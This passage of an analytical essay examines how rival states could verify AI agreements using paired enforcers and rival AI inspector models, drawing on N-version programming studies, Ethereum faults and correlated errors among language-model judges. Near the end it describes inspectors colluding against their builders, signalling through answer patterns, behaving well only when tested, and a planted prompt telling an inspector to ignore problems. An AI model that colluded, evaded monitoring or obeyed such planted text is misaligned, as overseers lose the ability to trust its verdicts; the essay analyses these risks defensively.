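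Separate devices would still need a barrier. If the host and the inspector each placed an instrument beside the warhead, the inspector's would measure the secret. Both instruments would have to sit in a sealed room like Cankaya's, under the same rule that both must agree, and the inspector's could never leave. Disagreement would do less damage than in an enforcer, though, because a host that wants credit for dismantling a warhead needs a confirmation and gains nothing if its own instrument doesn't give one.

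The historical record is weakest for AI data centres, because their owners want to keep the work secret and a computer that repeats a large model's calculations is vastly more complicated than a neutron detector or a 6502. Fujimoto and Benz add that arms-control instruments measure physical quantities that trained experts can check against objective standards, while no comparable method can detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it occurs. A rule about approved models or the amount of computation would be easier to check against such standards than a rule about how dangerous a model is.

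## Whether separately written programs fail independently

Hardly any arms-control instruments worked in pairs, so they offer little evidence on how often two separately built devices make the same mistake. Software engineers have much better evidence, because since the 1970s they have sometimes written the same program several times to protect against their own errors. In this technique, called N-version programming, N teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. All the versions then run on the same inputs, and a simple component called a voter compares the results and accepts the majority answer.

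Such a vote, like the two-out-of-three rule for enforcers, gives its full benefit only if the versions fail independently. Researchers in two early experiments assumed that they did and counted an answer as correct whenever the versions agreed.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported an experiment testing whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at their respective universities, the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote the programs.

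The program was for an imaginary anti-missile system. It checked up to 100 radar echoes against 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Nine students in Virginia and 18 in California each wrote a version in the programming language Pascal, with instructions not to discuss the work. Each version then had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson gave every version a different 200, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

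Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from the reference. Each input stood for an unusual event on the radar, and they estimated that a million of them corresponded to about 20 years of service.

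Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more failed on each of 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog, calculates from the programs' individual failure rates that independent programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, about a tenth of the actual number. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

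A second program still helped a great deal on average. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13 of the million inputs, while an average single version failed on about 700. When one program was wrong, the other was therefore right about 98% of the time. Independent versions would have failed together on less than one of the million inputs.

In some pairs, running the second program would have caught none of the first one's mistakes. Version 8, written in Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, written in California, failed on every one of those inputs.

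### The same mistakes and different ones

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more versions. One common mistake was in testing whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked only one of these. The mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

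Programs with the same mistake did not always fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding sometimes made their results differ. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each student's program, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

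In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that separately written programs could fail on the same inputs because of apparently unrelated mistakes in different parts of the solution. Some of these inputs were special cases that caused trouble at several points in the calculation. They concluded that minor changes in how teams developed the software would do little to prevent this.

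Working at different universities and having more experience did little to prevent shared faults either. All the common faults that Knight and Leveson found in their first analysis involved versions from both universities. The student with the most experience of this type of software, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others. The students gave very similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

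### The dispute with Avizienis

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had helped to develop N-version programming, disputed the result. He and several of his former students argued that the students in the experiment had written their programs too casually, that the problem was too small to allow much variety, and that 200 tests were too few. Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that he wrote that the numbers measured only a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". His own group had written six versions of a flight-control program, each in a different programming language. The group removed 82 faults before accepting the programs and found only one pair of identical faults among them.

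Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make programs fail together and programs with identical faults can fail separately. The group in Los Angeles had published no failure rates, so nobody could calculate whether its versions failed together more often than chance would predict. The Los Angeles programmers were also students. The average version in the 1986 experiment had failed on 0.07% of inputs. An earlier experiment by Avizienis's group had an average failure rate of 27%, although its 100 test cases may have been chosen to be difficult.

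The best support for Knight and Leveson came from a NASA study in which four universities produced 20 versions of another program. Its researchers, who included one of Avizienis's former students, ran them on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. The dispute left open how much a stricter development process would reduce joint failures, because nobody had compared two processes on the same problem. All these experiments used small programs written by students. Knight and Leveson said their result might not extend to other programs and did not show that N-version programming was useless.

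One criticism matters more for ordinary software than for enforcers. Mark Joseph, another of Avizienis's former students, pointed out that a vote produces a wrong answer only if the failing versions give the same wrong answer. Two programs that each produce 241 results can fail in different ways, and the voter will detect the difference. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. An enforcer that reports only "breach" or "no breach" lacks the protection Joseph described, because any two enforcers that are wrong about a case must give the same answer.

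### Why hard cases make programs fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already explained mathematically why teams that never communicate can still produce programs that fail together. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) sets out the model in simpler terms. Suppose a very large number of teams each wrote a program to the same specification, and let θ(x) be the share of those programs that would fail on case x. Littlewood and colleagues call θ(x) the difficulty of the case.

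Now pick two of the programs at random. On any particular case they fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all cases gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E is the average and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs from case to case. The first term, (E[θ])², is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. Variance is never negative, so in this model two programs fail together at least as often as independent programs would, and exactly as often only if every case is equally difficult.

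To apply this to enforcers, suppose that 1% of breaches are hard to detect. Each of two systems misses half of these and only 0.05% of the rest. On its own, each system then misses

0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0005 = 0.55% of breaches.

If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.0055², or about 0.003% of breaches. In fact, both miss

0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.0005² = 0.25%,

which is about 83 times as many. The two teams did nothing wrong and shared nothing except the difficulty of the problem. When A's system misses a breach, there is a 91% chance that the breach was a hard one, and therefore a 45% chance that B's system misses it as well.

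The effect of overlapping misses depends on the agreement rule. If either system can trigger action alone, overlap raises the share of breaches that escape from 0.003%, the figure for independent misses, to 0.25%. If both must agree, overlap lowers that share slightly, from 1.1% to about 0.85%.

Requiring both systems to agree prevents fewer false alarms when their errors are correlated. If the figures above were false-alarm rates in innocent cases, this rule would reduce wrongful accusations from 0.55% to 0.25%, or by about half. With independent errors, it would reduce them by a factor of about 180. However strongly the errors are correlated, the rate of wrongful penalties under this rule can't exceed either party's own false-alarm rate.

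The model also assumes that cases arrive at random, but a state that wants to cheat would look for breaches that are hard to detect. If it used only the hardest 1%, each system would miss 50% of its breaches, and 25% would get past both. If enforcement required both systems to agree, 75% would escape. The parties could therefore learn very little about their protection against such a state from a miss rate of 0.55% in ordinary tests.

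### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use deliberately different methods, so that a case can be hard for one team and easy for the other. There are now two difficulty functions, θ_A and θ_B, and

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods and negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two programs built by different methods could, in theory, fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

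In the enforcer example, suppose 1% of breaches are still hard for A's system and 1% are still hard for B's, but not necessarily the same 1%. The table shows the effect of shrinking the overlap.

| Share of A's hard breaches that are also hard for B | Both systems miss | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.25% | 83 times as often |
| Half | 0.125% | 41 times as often |
| One in ten | 0.025% | 8 times as often |
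| One in a hundred | 0.003% | the same |
| None | 0.0005% | one-sixth as often |

The overlap has to fall to one hard breach in a hundred before the systems perform as they would if they failed independently. But halving the overlap halves the joint misses, so even partly different methods are useful.

The most reliable way to make the enforcers' methods differ is to have them measure different things. Aircraft carry several instruments that estimate speed or altitude from different physical principles. Similarly, one enforcer might count operations at the chips while the other monitored a data centre's electricity use and network traffic. A training run disguised in the chip records might still show up in the electricity use.

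The detailed AI proposals mostly leave little room for separately built versions to differ. FlexHEG's paired guard processors have to follow a specification that settles every detail of their output, and the computers in Cankaya's sealed room have to reproduce a model's answers exactly. Knight and Leveson saw the same problem in Avizienis's flight-control experiment, whose 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results so that the voter could compare the versions. They argued that this left the programmers so little freedom that the versions had nearly the same design. Cankaya's computers can differ more when they screen the work for forbidden uses, because they have to agree only on the verdict.

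Aircraft makers disagree about whether separately written software is worth the trouble. Airbus used it in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340, but did not rely on it to get the aircraft certified. Boeing decided against it for the 777, because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps to catch mistakes in the requirements. Each company used more than one type of processor.

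Engineered systems also often have a safe state, which treaties lack. The Swedish railways ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and turned the signals red if the results differed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps, and a lasting disagreement disconnected the system so that backup procedures could take over. Delaying a train does limited harm, but rivals who disagree about a breach have no safe default, since either outcome can do serious harm.

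### Versions written by AI

N-version programming stayed mostly within aviation, railways and nuclear safety, partly because separate teams are expensive. Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs with little help, have made extra versions cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents, using the original specification, 200 acceptance tests and a million random inputs.

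Twenty-three language models, running in five agent systems, each wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 versions, 48 passed the acceptance tests. More than half of these then handled all one million inputs correctly, but the rest failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

| | Knight and Leveson: students | Ron and colleagues: coding agents |
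|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 127 | about 115 |
| Average failures of one version | about 700 | about 390 |
| Average failures of three versions that vote | about 40 | about 130 |

Using a different programming language or agent system did little to keep versions from failing on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues found 146 pairs of versions in different languages in which both versions failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs the two versions failed on exactly the same inputs. The same was true of 87 of the 158 such pairs from different agent systems.

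Most of the joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions require the smallest circle that contains three points, but many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three. For some triangles the two circles are the same, but if the points lie almost on a straight line, the circle through all three is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. The formula for the circle through three points is standard, and anyone who uses it without checking what the condition requires will make the same mistake.

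Ron and colleagues present their results as strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Voting reduced the average number of failures by about two-thirds, and 68% of the possible three-version groups never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. But voting had reduced the students' failures by a factor of about 17. Much of the agents' improvement came from outvoting one very bad version, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average version would have failed about 173 times, not far above the average of 131 for three versions that voted. Voting could not correct a mistake that many of the versions shared.

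The experiment used one small problem and one version from each combination of agent, model and language, so the exact counts would probably change if someone repeated it. The models' training data may also have included the problem's specification and solutions to similar geometry problems, which would make shared mistakes more likely. A government building an enforcer for a new treaty would have fewer published examples to copy, but its coding agents would still have learned from much of the same text as its rival's.

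### Ethereum's separately written programs

Ethereum provides evidence from daily use. It is a public blockchain, a shared ledger that thousands of computers keep in step. Its developers encourage participants to run several separately written programs, called clients, so that a fault in one does not bring down the whole network. Teams in different countries write the clients from the same public specification.

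Participants known as validators deposit ether, Ethereum's currency, and vote on each new block of transactions. A block becomes final once validators with two-thirds of the total deposits have voted for it. If a validator casts contradictory votes, the network destroys part of its deposit without anyone having to decide on a penalty.

The two-thirds rule determines how much damage a faulty client can do. If validators with less than a third of the deposits run it, the others can still make blocks final. If validators with more than a third run it, the fault can keep blocks from becoming final until somebody fixes it. If they hold more than two-thirds, they could make an invalid block final.

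On 24 February 2025, developers tried out an upgrade called Pectra on Holesky, a test network where the currency has no value. The upgrade required clients to read new deposits directly from an address that differs between networks. Three separately written clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had the wrong address for Holesky and accepted an invalid block that two others, Erigon and Reth, rejected. Most validators relied on one of the three faulty clients and so voted for the wrong version of the ledger.

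The address was easy to correct, but blocks on Holesky did not become final again until 10 March, two weeks later. Many validators had already voted for the wrong version, and voting for the correct one could count as a contradictory vote and cost them their deposits. The rule against cheating therefore made it harder for honest validators to correct a mistake. An AI agreement with automatic penalties could have the same problem if corrected reports counted as evidence of lying.

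The second incident affected the main network on 4 December 2025, hours after an upgrade called Fusaka. Computers running Prysm, one of the clients that handle voting, received votes that referred to an old state of the ledger. To check them, Prysm repeatedly recalculated past states until it ran short of computing resources. According to the Prysm developers' post-mortem, the network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks over about four and a half hours, and validators lost about 382 ether in rewards. The share of validators taking part fell to about 75% but stayed above two-thirds, so blocks continued to become final.

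Ethereum got through the December fault because validators were using other voting clients that did not have it. About half of them ran Lighthouse, and a similar fault there would have stopped blocks from becoming final. Blocks had already stopped becoming final in May 2023, when a flood of old votes overloaded two clients, Prysm and Teku. This happened twice within about a day, the second time for more than an hour. Separate teams had written different code for the two clients, but both responded to the load with the same computationally heavy calculation.

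A two-party agreement has less room for error than Ethereum does. Each enforcer has half of the votes, so the other can never outvote a faulty one. Anyone can also inspect Ethereum's clients, and their developers test upgrades together and discuss faults publicly. Rival governments would be much less willing to allow this openness for systems that monitor each other's data centres.

### Sources of error that rivals would still share

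The agreement would be the most persistent source of shared errors. Two enforcers have to apply the same rule, so a gap in the rule affects both. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the common faults they found came from ambiguity in their specification, which another experiment had already helped to correct. But Ron and colleagues traced some failures to that specification, which didn't make clear how a program should compare certain angles when allowing for rounding. A treaty written in diplomatic language would leave much more unclear. If both teams misread it in the same way, their systems would make the same mistake, and if they read it differently, their systems would disagree in cases where nobody had cheated.

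Knight and Leveson describe an earlier method that could reduce this problem. Two groups each write a specification in a formal mathematical language, and researchers compare the two before anyone writes a program. A and B could each translate the treaty into a formal specification and settle the differences before building anything. Comparing them would reveal disagreements, but not mistakes that both governments made in the same way.

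The two systems would also depend on much of the same evidence. In Cankaya's design, the three computers receive the same data from the monitored party. If that party hid work before it reached the network taps, all three could work correctly and still miss it. Separate sensors at different points would help, but the monitored party controls the site and may not allow them.

Textbooks and training are harder to separate. The students in 1986 could use any reference books, which Knight and Leveson considered realistic because two companies might use the same ones. Engineers in Washington and Beijing learn the same mathematics and read many of the same papers on how to recognise a training run. Methods that experts in both countries consider standard would tend to fail on the same unusual cases.

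Of the sources of shared errors, common suppliers are the most likely to become less important. American export controls have pushed China to develop its own AI chips, and each government has security reasons to avoid the other's components. But many programs use the same open-source libraries and compilers, and a fault in one of these could affect both enforcers. The parties could exchange component lists and replace some of the components they share, although each side would also learn where to attack the other.

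Knight and Leveson had to rely on students not to talk to each other, whereas rival governments would try to keep their designs secret from each other. Secrecy would prevent one team's mistakes from spreading to the other, but it would not make hard cases any easier. Joint testing could undo some of the benefit, because tests that both systems had to pass would remove the same faults and leave the same ones behind. Each side could therefore keep some of its tests private, as Knight and Leveson did when they gave every program its own 200 tests.

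Even with these precautions, nobody could assume that the remaining errors were independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption for systems that must almost never fail. By Littlewood and colleagues' figures, an owner would have to see a system handle about 4,600 cases without a miss to be 99% confident that it misses no more than one in 1,000. At the rate of ten real breaches a year in the imaginary example, that would take 460 years.

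To test whether their two systems fail independently, the rivals would have to stage breaches by running forbidden work on a test cluster. They could count the breaches both systems missed and compare that number with the number expected from independent failures, as Knight and Leveson did for separately written programs. The result would depend on how closely the staged breaches resembled real cheating, and each government would have a reason to keep its best methods out of the test.

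## Language models from rival countries as compliance judges

Guard processors count operations and network taps compute hashes, so each task has a definite answer that two systems can both reach. But some of the rules Cankaya suggests require judgement. Under a ban on fraud and covert influence campaigns, somebody has to decide whether a chatbot's answer served one, and under a rule that new models need approval, somebody has to decide which ones to approve. Cankaya and colleagues describe their fingerprints as raw evidence and leave the judgement about compliance to a later step. People can't read millions of answers a day, and the monitored state would not let its rival's officials read them anyway. The work would probably be done by AI inspectors, language models that read a record and judge it against a written rule.

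### How the inspectors would reach a verdict

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot in A's data centre to write 200 social-media posts about a disputed island, each in a different person's voice. If B's random check selects this exchange, each party's model reads the text and the same rule in the sealed room, then chooses from a short list of answers, such as "breach", "no breach" and "unsure". The room compares only these choices, not the models' explanations, because different models would word their explanations differently and an explanation could leak A's secrets.

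Approving a new model takes more evidence. The inspectors would have to question it, study its test results and perhaps read parts of its training record. They could do this in different ways, which might make their errors more independent.

B also has to decide which model to put in A's building. A could try to steal B's best model, so B may prefer one that anyone can download. But A could then test wordings on its own copy until it found some that got past the model.

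### A prototype with one inspector

In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) built a system with a single inspector, a language model. (Rowstron works at ARIA, the agency that commissioned the flexHEG papers.) The monitored party keeps its files, and the verifying party sends questions. The model reads the files and answers only true, false, unsure or error. A fixed filter blocks any other output, so the verifying party can't get quotes from the files by tricking the model. The design puts the model in an isolated part of a chip that can prove which software it is running.

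Even one-word answers can leak secrets. The verifying party could ask whether the first digit of a secret key is 1, then ask the same about each digit after it. Rowstron limits a session to about 40 questions. Each answer is one of four words and carries at most two bits, so a session can leak at most about 80 bits, too few to reveal a 256-bit key. Four sessions could leak 320 bits, though, so an agreement meant to last for years would need a limit across all sessions or a fixed list of questions.

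The monitored party could also plant a sentence in its files telling the inspecting model to ignore any problems. Rowstron does not think the model can avoid reading such a sentence, so the system keeps a running hash of everything the model reads and requires the monitored party to sign it, which leaves evidence of the trick. This would deter a state less than a company that fears a lawsuit, because no court could force a state to open its files.

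Rowstron tested the prototype on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. Two of the five questions were whether the code implemented the paper and whether the paper's results came from it. When the inspector was given the right paper, it answered yes in 37 of 42 cases, and after checking the other five, Rowstron thought those answers were correct too. All 42 answers were no when it was given a randomly chosen wrong paper. In a separate check of Rowstron's own project, the inspector detected that a draft described question limits that the code did not yet include.

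The other three questions asked whether the code was complete, whether it was of production quality and whether its cryptography was correct. None of them depended on the paper, but 18 of the 63 answers changed when Rowstron repeated the audit with the wrong paper. Rowstron puts the change at less than 20%, apparently counting all 105 answers, and says that most of the changed answers were borderline. The same model therefore gave different answers to 29% of the questions that needed most judgement, although the code had not changed. Two rival inspectors would probably disagree at least as often on such questions, even if nobody cheated.

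The test has other limits. Rowstron imitated the secure hardware in software, sent the files to Google's Gemini 3 Pro over the internet and did not check every answer by hand. Each audit of a codebase took 20 to 85 minutes. The design also assumes one inspector that both sides trust, which rivals lack. Each rival could instead run its own copy of the system, with its own model, in the sealed room.

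### Correcting agreement for chance

If the two inspectors agreed most of the time, the parties would want to know whether that meant anything. Two inspectors that are each right 90% of the time will often agree even if their errors are independent. Over 1,000 cases, they would both be right in 810 (0.9 × 0.9) and both be wrong in 10 (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree in 820.

Suppose they actually agree in 900 cases, and are both right in 850 and both wrong in 50. They then have 80 more agreements than chance predicts, out of a possible 180:

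(0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

A score of 0 means that the inspectors agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 means that they are always right or wrong together. Here the inspectors agree in 90% of cases, but they are wrong together five times as often as independent inspectors would be. If each were right half the time, they would agree by chance in 500 cases, and the same 900 agreements would give a score of 0.8.

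Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this score for multiple-choice questions. Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each answer. For a verdict with two possible values and no probabilities, it reduces to the simple formula.

They applied it to 130 models, sorted into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made mistakes that were more alike. Question difficulty did not seem to explain much of this, since similarity was only slightly higher on hard questions.

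Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the marked models' accuracy. One judge, a large version of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama, although Llama was more accurate than the small Qwen. A state's inspector might therefore approve its own country's new models too readily, even if nobody told it to.

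### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

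When inspectors report only "breach" or "no breach", the important figure is how often they are wrong on the same case. Two 2026 studies measured this for language models acting as judges.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three competing American companies. The models chose the better of two answers in 400 cases that already had a trusted label. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and any two models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if they erred independently. This means that when one model was wrong, a given other model was also wrong about 60% of the time. On 300 cases from a safety dataset, which is closer to an inspector's work, average accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. A majority vote of the three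 was right only 68% of the time, less often than the average single model.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of six American models, one French model and two Chinese models, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3. The models had to decide whether a statement followed from a short text, contradicted it or did neither, which is similar to deciding whether a record falls under a rule. For each of 1,000 items, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with a predicted 94% for independent judges and 71.8% for Qwen alone.

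Kohli converts such results into an effective number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, it is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

The nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Two inspectors with the same correlation would be worth about 1.4. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.46.

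*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how much agreement counts as excessive depends on what researchers assume independent models would do, and on which models and questions they include. Kohli, for example, attributes only about 7% of the shortfall in accuracy to difficult items, or 14% with a finer grading of difficulty. But difficulty was graded by how much people disagreed about an item, and different items may be difficult for models. For an enforcer, the number of joint errors matters more than their cause, because a shared mistake does the same harm whether it comes from similar training or from a hard case.

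### What shared errors do to the agreement rule

The effect is easiest to see in the imaginary year used earlier, with 10,000 cases, 10 breaches, a 10% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. If two inspectors each make an error with probability p and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both make it is p² + ρ × p × (1 − p). With ρ = 0.56, both raise a false alarm in 0.56% of innocent cases, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent. The table assumes that a penalty requires both inspectors to agree and that the correlation is the same for misses and false alarms.

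| Correlation between the inspectors' errors | Breaches caught (of 10) | False accusations | Cases on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 8.1 | 1 | 200 |
| 0.39 (Kohli's average) | 8.5 | 40 | 122 |
| 0.56 (Hossain and colleagues' three models) | 8.6 | 56 | 88 |

One inspector alone would make 100 false accusations. A second inspector, as similar to the first as the three American models are to each other, would remove only 44 of them. The basic guarantee against false accusation would still hold, but the second inspector would strengthen it much less than the parties might expect. Similar inspectors would also disagree less often, so fewer cases would go to an investigation.

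### Would a Chinese and an American model err independently?

Kohli did not group the results by country, but they don't suggest that Chinese origin makes much difference. Pairs of models from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44, slightly above the 0.39 for pairs from different companies. DeepSeek's errors overlapped with the rest of the panel's more than almost any other model's did. Its correlation with the French model Mistral Large 3 was 0.56, the third highest of the 36 pairs. Hossain and colleagues' study is more recent, but its strongest judges were all American.

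Similar training is a likely reason that the models make similar errors. Developers in both countries collect much of the same public text from the web, and some train their models on text that other companies' models wrote. They also turn raw models into assistants with similar methods. Nobody has established how much each of these contributes. Hossain and colleagues retrained three small models with a common method for improving a model's judgements and found that the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The training was very short, so this is weak evidence about what such methods do in the largest models. Goel and colleagues found that similarity increased more steeply with accuracy in models trained to follow instructions, and that changing a model's basic design might not be enough to make it err differently.

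A large gap in ability does reduce the overlap in errors. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of the strongest models correlated at only 0.07 with those of small, freely available ones. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, so a party that chose one for its independence would have a judge that was wrong about four times as often as the strongest models.

How well each model knows a particular country could make a smaller difference. *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (2026) found that American models did worse than Chinese ones on questions about traditional Chinese culture. The two inspectors might therefore make different mistakes on records full of Chinese allusions, though mainly because the American one would make more.

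### Honest disagreement

Models that make mostly the same mistakes on neutral questions can also divide along national lines on political ones. *Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked four models to rate economic and security policies, randomly telling them that the United States, the European Union, China or Russia supported each one. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini rated the same policy substantially lower when told that China or Russia supported it. DeepSeek was the main exception. In their explanations, the models often treated Western support as a sign of credibility and Chinese or Russian support as a sign of risks such as surveillance.

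*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) also found clear political bias when models had to choose between two countries' accounts of a historical event. In some tests, the researchers told the models to answer as a Chinese patriot. A government could give its inspector model a similar instruction, or train it to follow official positions, and regard this as correcting a foreign bias.

The request for 200 posts about a disputed island shows how this could cause deadlock. A's inspector might classify the posts as a citizens' campaign for a claim that everyone in A considers obvious, while B's classifies them as covert propaganda. Both would be applying the rule as their builders understand it. The room would release no verdict, and B could not tell whether A's inspector had judged honestly or simply reported what A wanted. If the parties got used to excusing such cases, A could run real influence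 campaigns on political subjects without risk.

Chinese and American models may share more values than the politics suggests. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared models' answers to questionnaires about morals and values with those of Chinese and American people, and found that American values persist in Chinese models. This would make deadlock less frequent, but it would also give Beijing a reason not to trust an inspector based on an ordinary Chinese model.

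One possible remedy is to hide the countries' names. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used AI judges to score whether other models treated two countries differently, and found that removing the names changed the scores only a little. However, those judges did not have to decide which country was in the right. Hiding names would also do little in the sealed room, where every record B's inspector examines is known to come from A's data centre.

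Agreeing on examples would probably help more. Before the agreement took effect, the two governments could give their inspectors several thousand invented cases, see where the inspectors disagreed, and either settle those cases by negotiation or exclude them from the rule. This would work best for offences that both governments recognise, such as fraud. For political influence, the examples might show that the two governments had never agreed on what they were banning.

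### Binding each state's own agents

Besides using AI to judge each other's work after the event, states could build an agreement's rules into their own AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, proposes agents that would follow their government's orders except those that required them to break a designated treaty. The treaty could, for example, forbid agents to attack another country's critical infrastructure.

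The article offers this as an answer to three obstacles to AI agreements: monitoring is intrusive, promises to share the benefits of AI are hard to enforce later, and states or their agents may exploit loopholes. If A's agents would refuse a forbidden order, B would have less need to read A's records. The agents would interpret the treaty by the usual rules of international law or by special rules written into the treaty, and a tribunal might settle disputes. The state that deployed the agents would be legally responsible for their actions. The article focuses on agents that states deploy and sets aside those of private companies, so it does not cover the chatbot's customers.

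Such agents would help B only if B could confirm that A was using them, since A could show B a well-behaved model and run a different one. Cankaya's computers could do this check, because they should seldom differ on something as simple as whether a data centre ran only approved models. The difficult judgement, whether a model really refuses forbidden orders, would then come up once for each new model instead of millions of times a day, and people from both governments could take part in it.

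Each state's agents could still interpret an ambiguous treaty in that state's favour. If two inspectors interpreted it differently, their disagreement would be visible, but two sets of agents could follow different interpretations for years before anyone noticed.

### When the inspectors agree against their builders

All these designs assume that an AI inspector works for the state that built it. If both models ended up with aims their developers did not intend, the inspectors could agree on verdicts that neither government would accept. For example, both might approve work that gave AI systems more freedom from human control. Under the agreement rule, this would count as strong evidence of compliance.

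Two inspectors with similar training could have the same unwanted tendency and act on it without communicating, just as models share ordinary mistakes. Goel and colleagues mention that similarity between models could make it easier for several of them to scheme together. If the inspectors could communicate, for instance through patterns in their choice between "unsure" and "no breach", they could also coordinate on individual cases.

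*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, describes an extreme form of this problem. In one of its endings, the American and Chinese governments let their AIs design a joint successor that is supposed to keep the peace. Both AIs have developed their own goals by then, and the successor serves those goals instead of the two countries. The story is fiction, not evidence that real systems would behave this way, but it shows how a jointly built enforcer could fail if the governments relied on AI to design it and could not check the design themselves. Each government might think its own AI was protecting it from the other's.

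Separate inspectors are safer than a joint one only as long as they can't cooperate. The parties could keep them from exchanging messages, limit them to fixed answers and delete their memory after each case, as Rowstron's inspector already does. They could also mix staged breaches into the real cases to catch two inspectors that both cleared one. The staged cases would have to look exactly like real ones, because a capable model might recognise a test and behave well only then. A party could also use an older, less capable model, which is less likely to have plans of its own but would make more mistakes.

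## Missiles and funds that need more than one key

Even if two inspectors agree on a verdict, somebody has to authorise what follows, and a state that distrusts its rival will want a veto. Under the flexHEG design, each major state would hold a key for signing changes to the chips' rules. Armies and banks have long used systems that need several keys. Britain and the United States shared control of a force of nuclear missiles in this way from 1958 to 1963, and companies that hold cryptocurrency often require several people to approve a large transfer.

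### Two officers and one missile

The United States stationed 60 Thor missiles in eastern England, each with a range of 1,500 miles and a warhead about 100 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. American officials first wanted their own servicemen to run the sites, but this was awkward for the British government at home, according to the Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*. Royal Air Force (RAF) crews operated the missiles instead, while an American law, the McMahon Act, kept the warheads under American control.

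According to *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000), the agreement of February 1958 made any launch "a matter for joint decision by the two governments". At each missile, an RAF officer held the key that started the launch sequence and a US Air Force officer held the key that armed the warhead, so neither could launch an armed missile alone.

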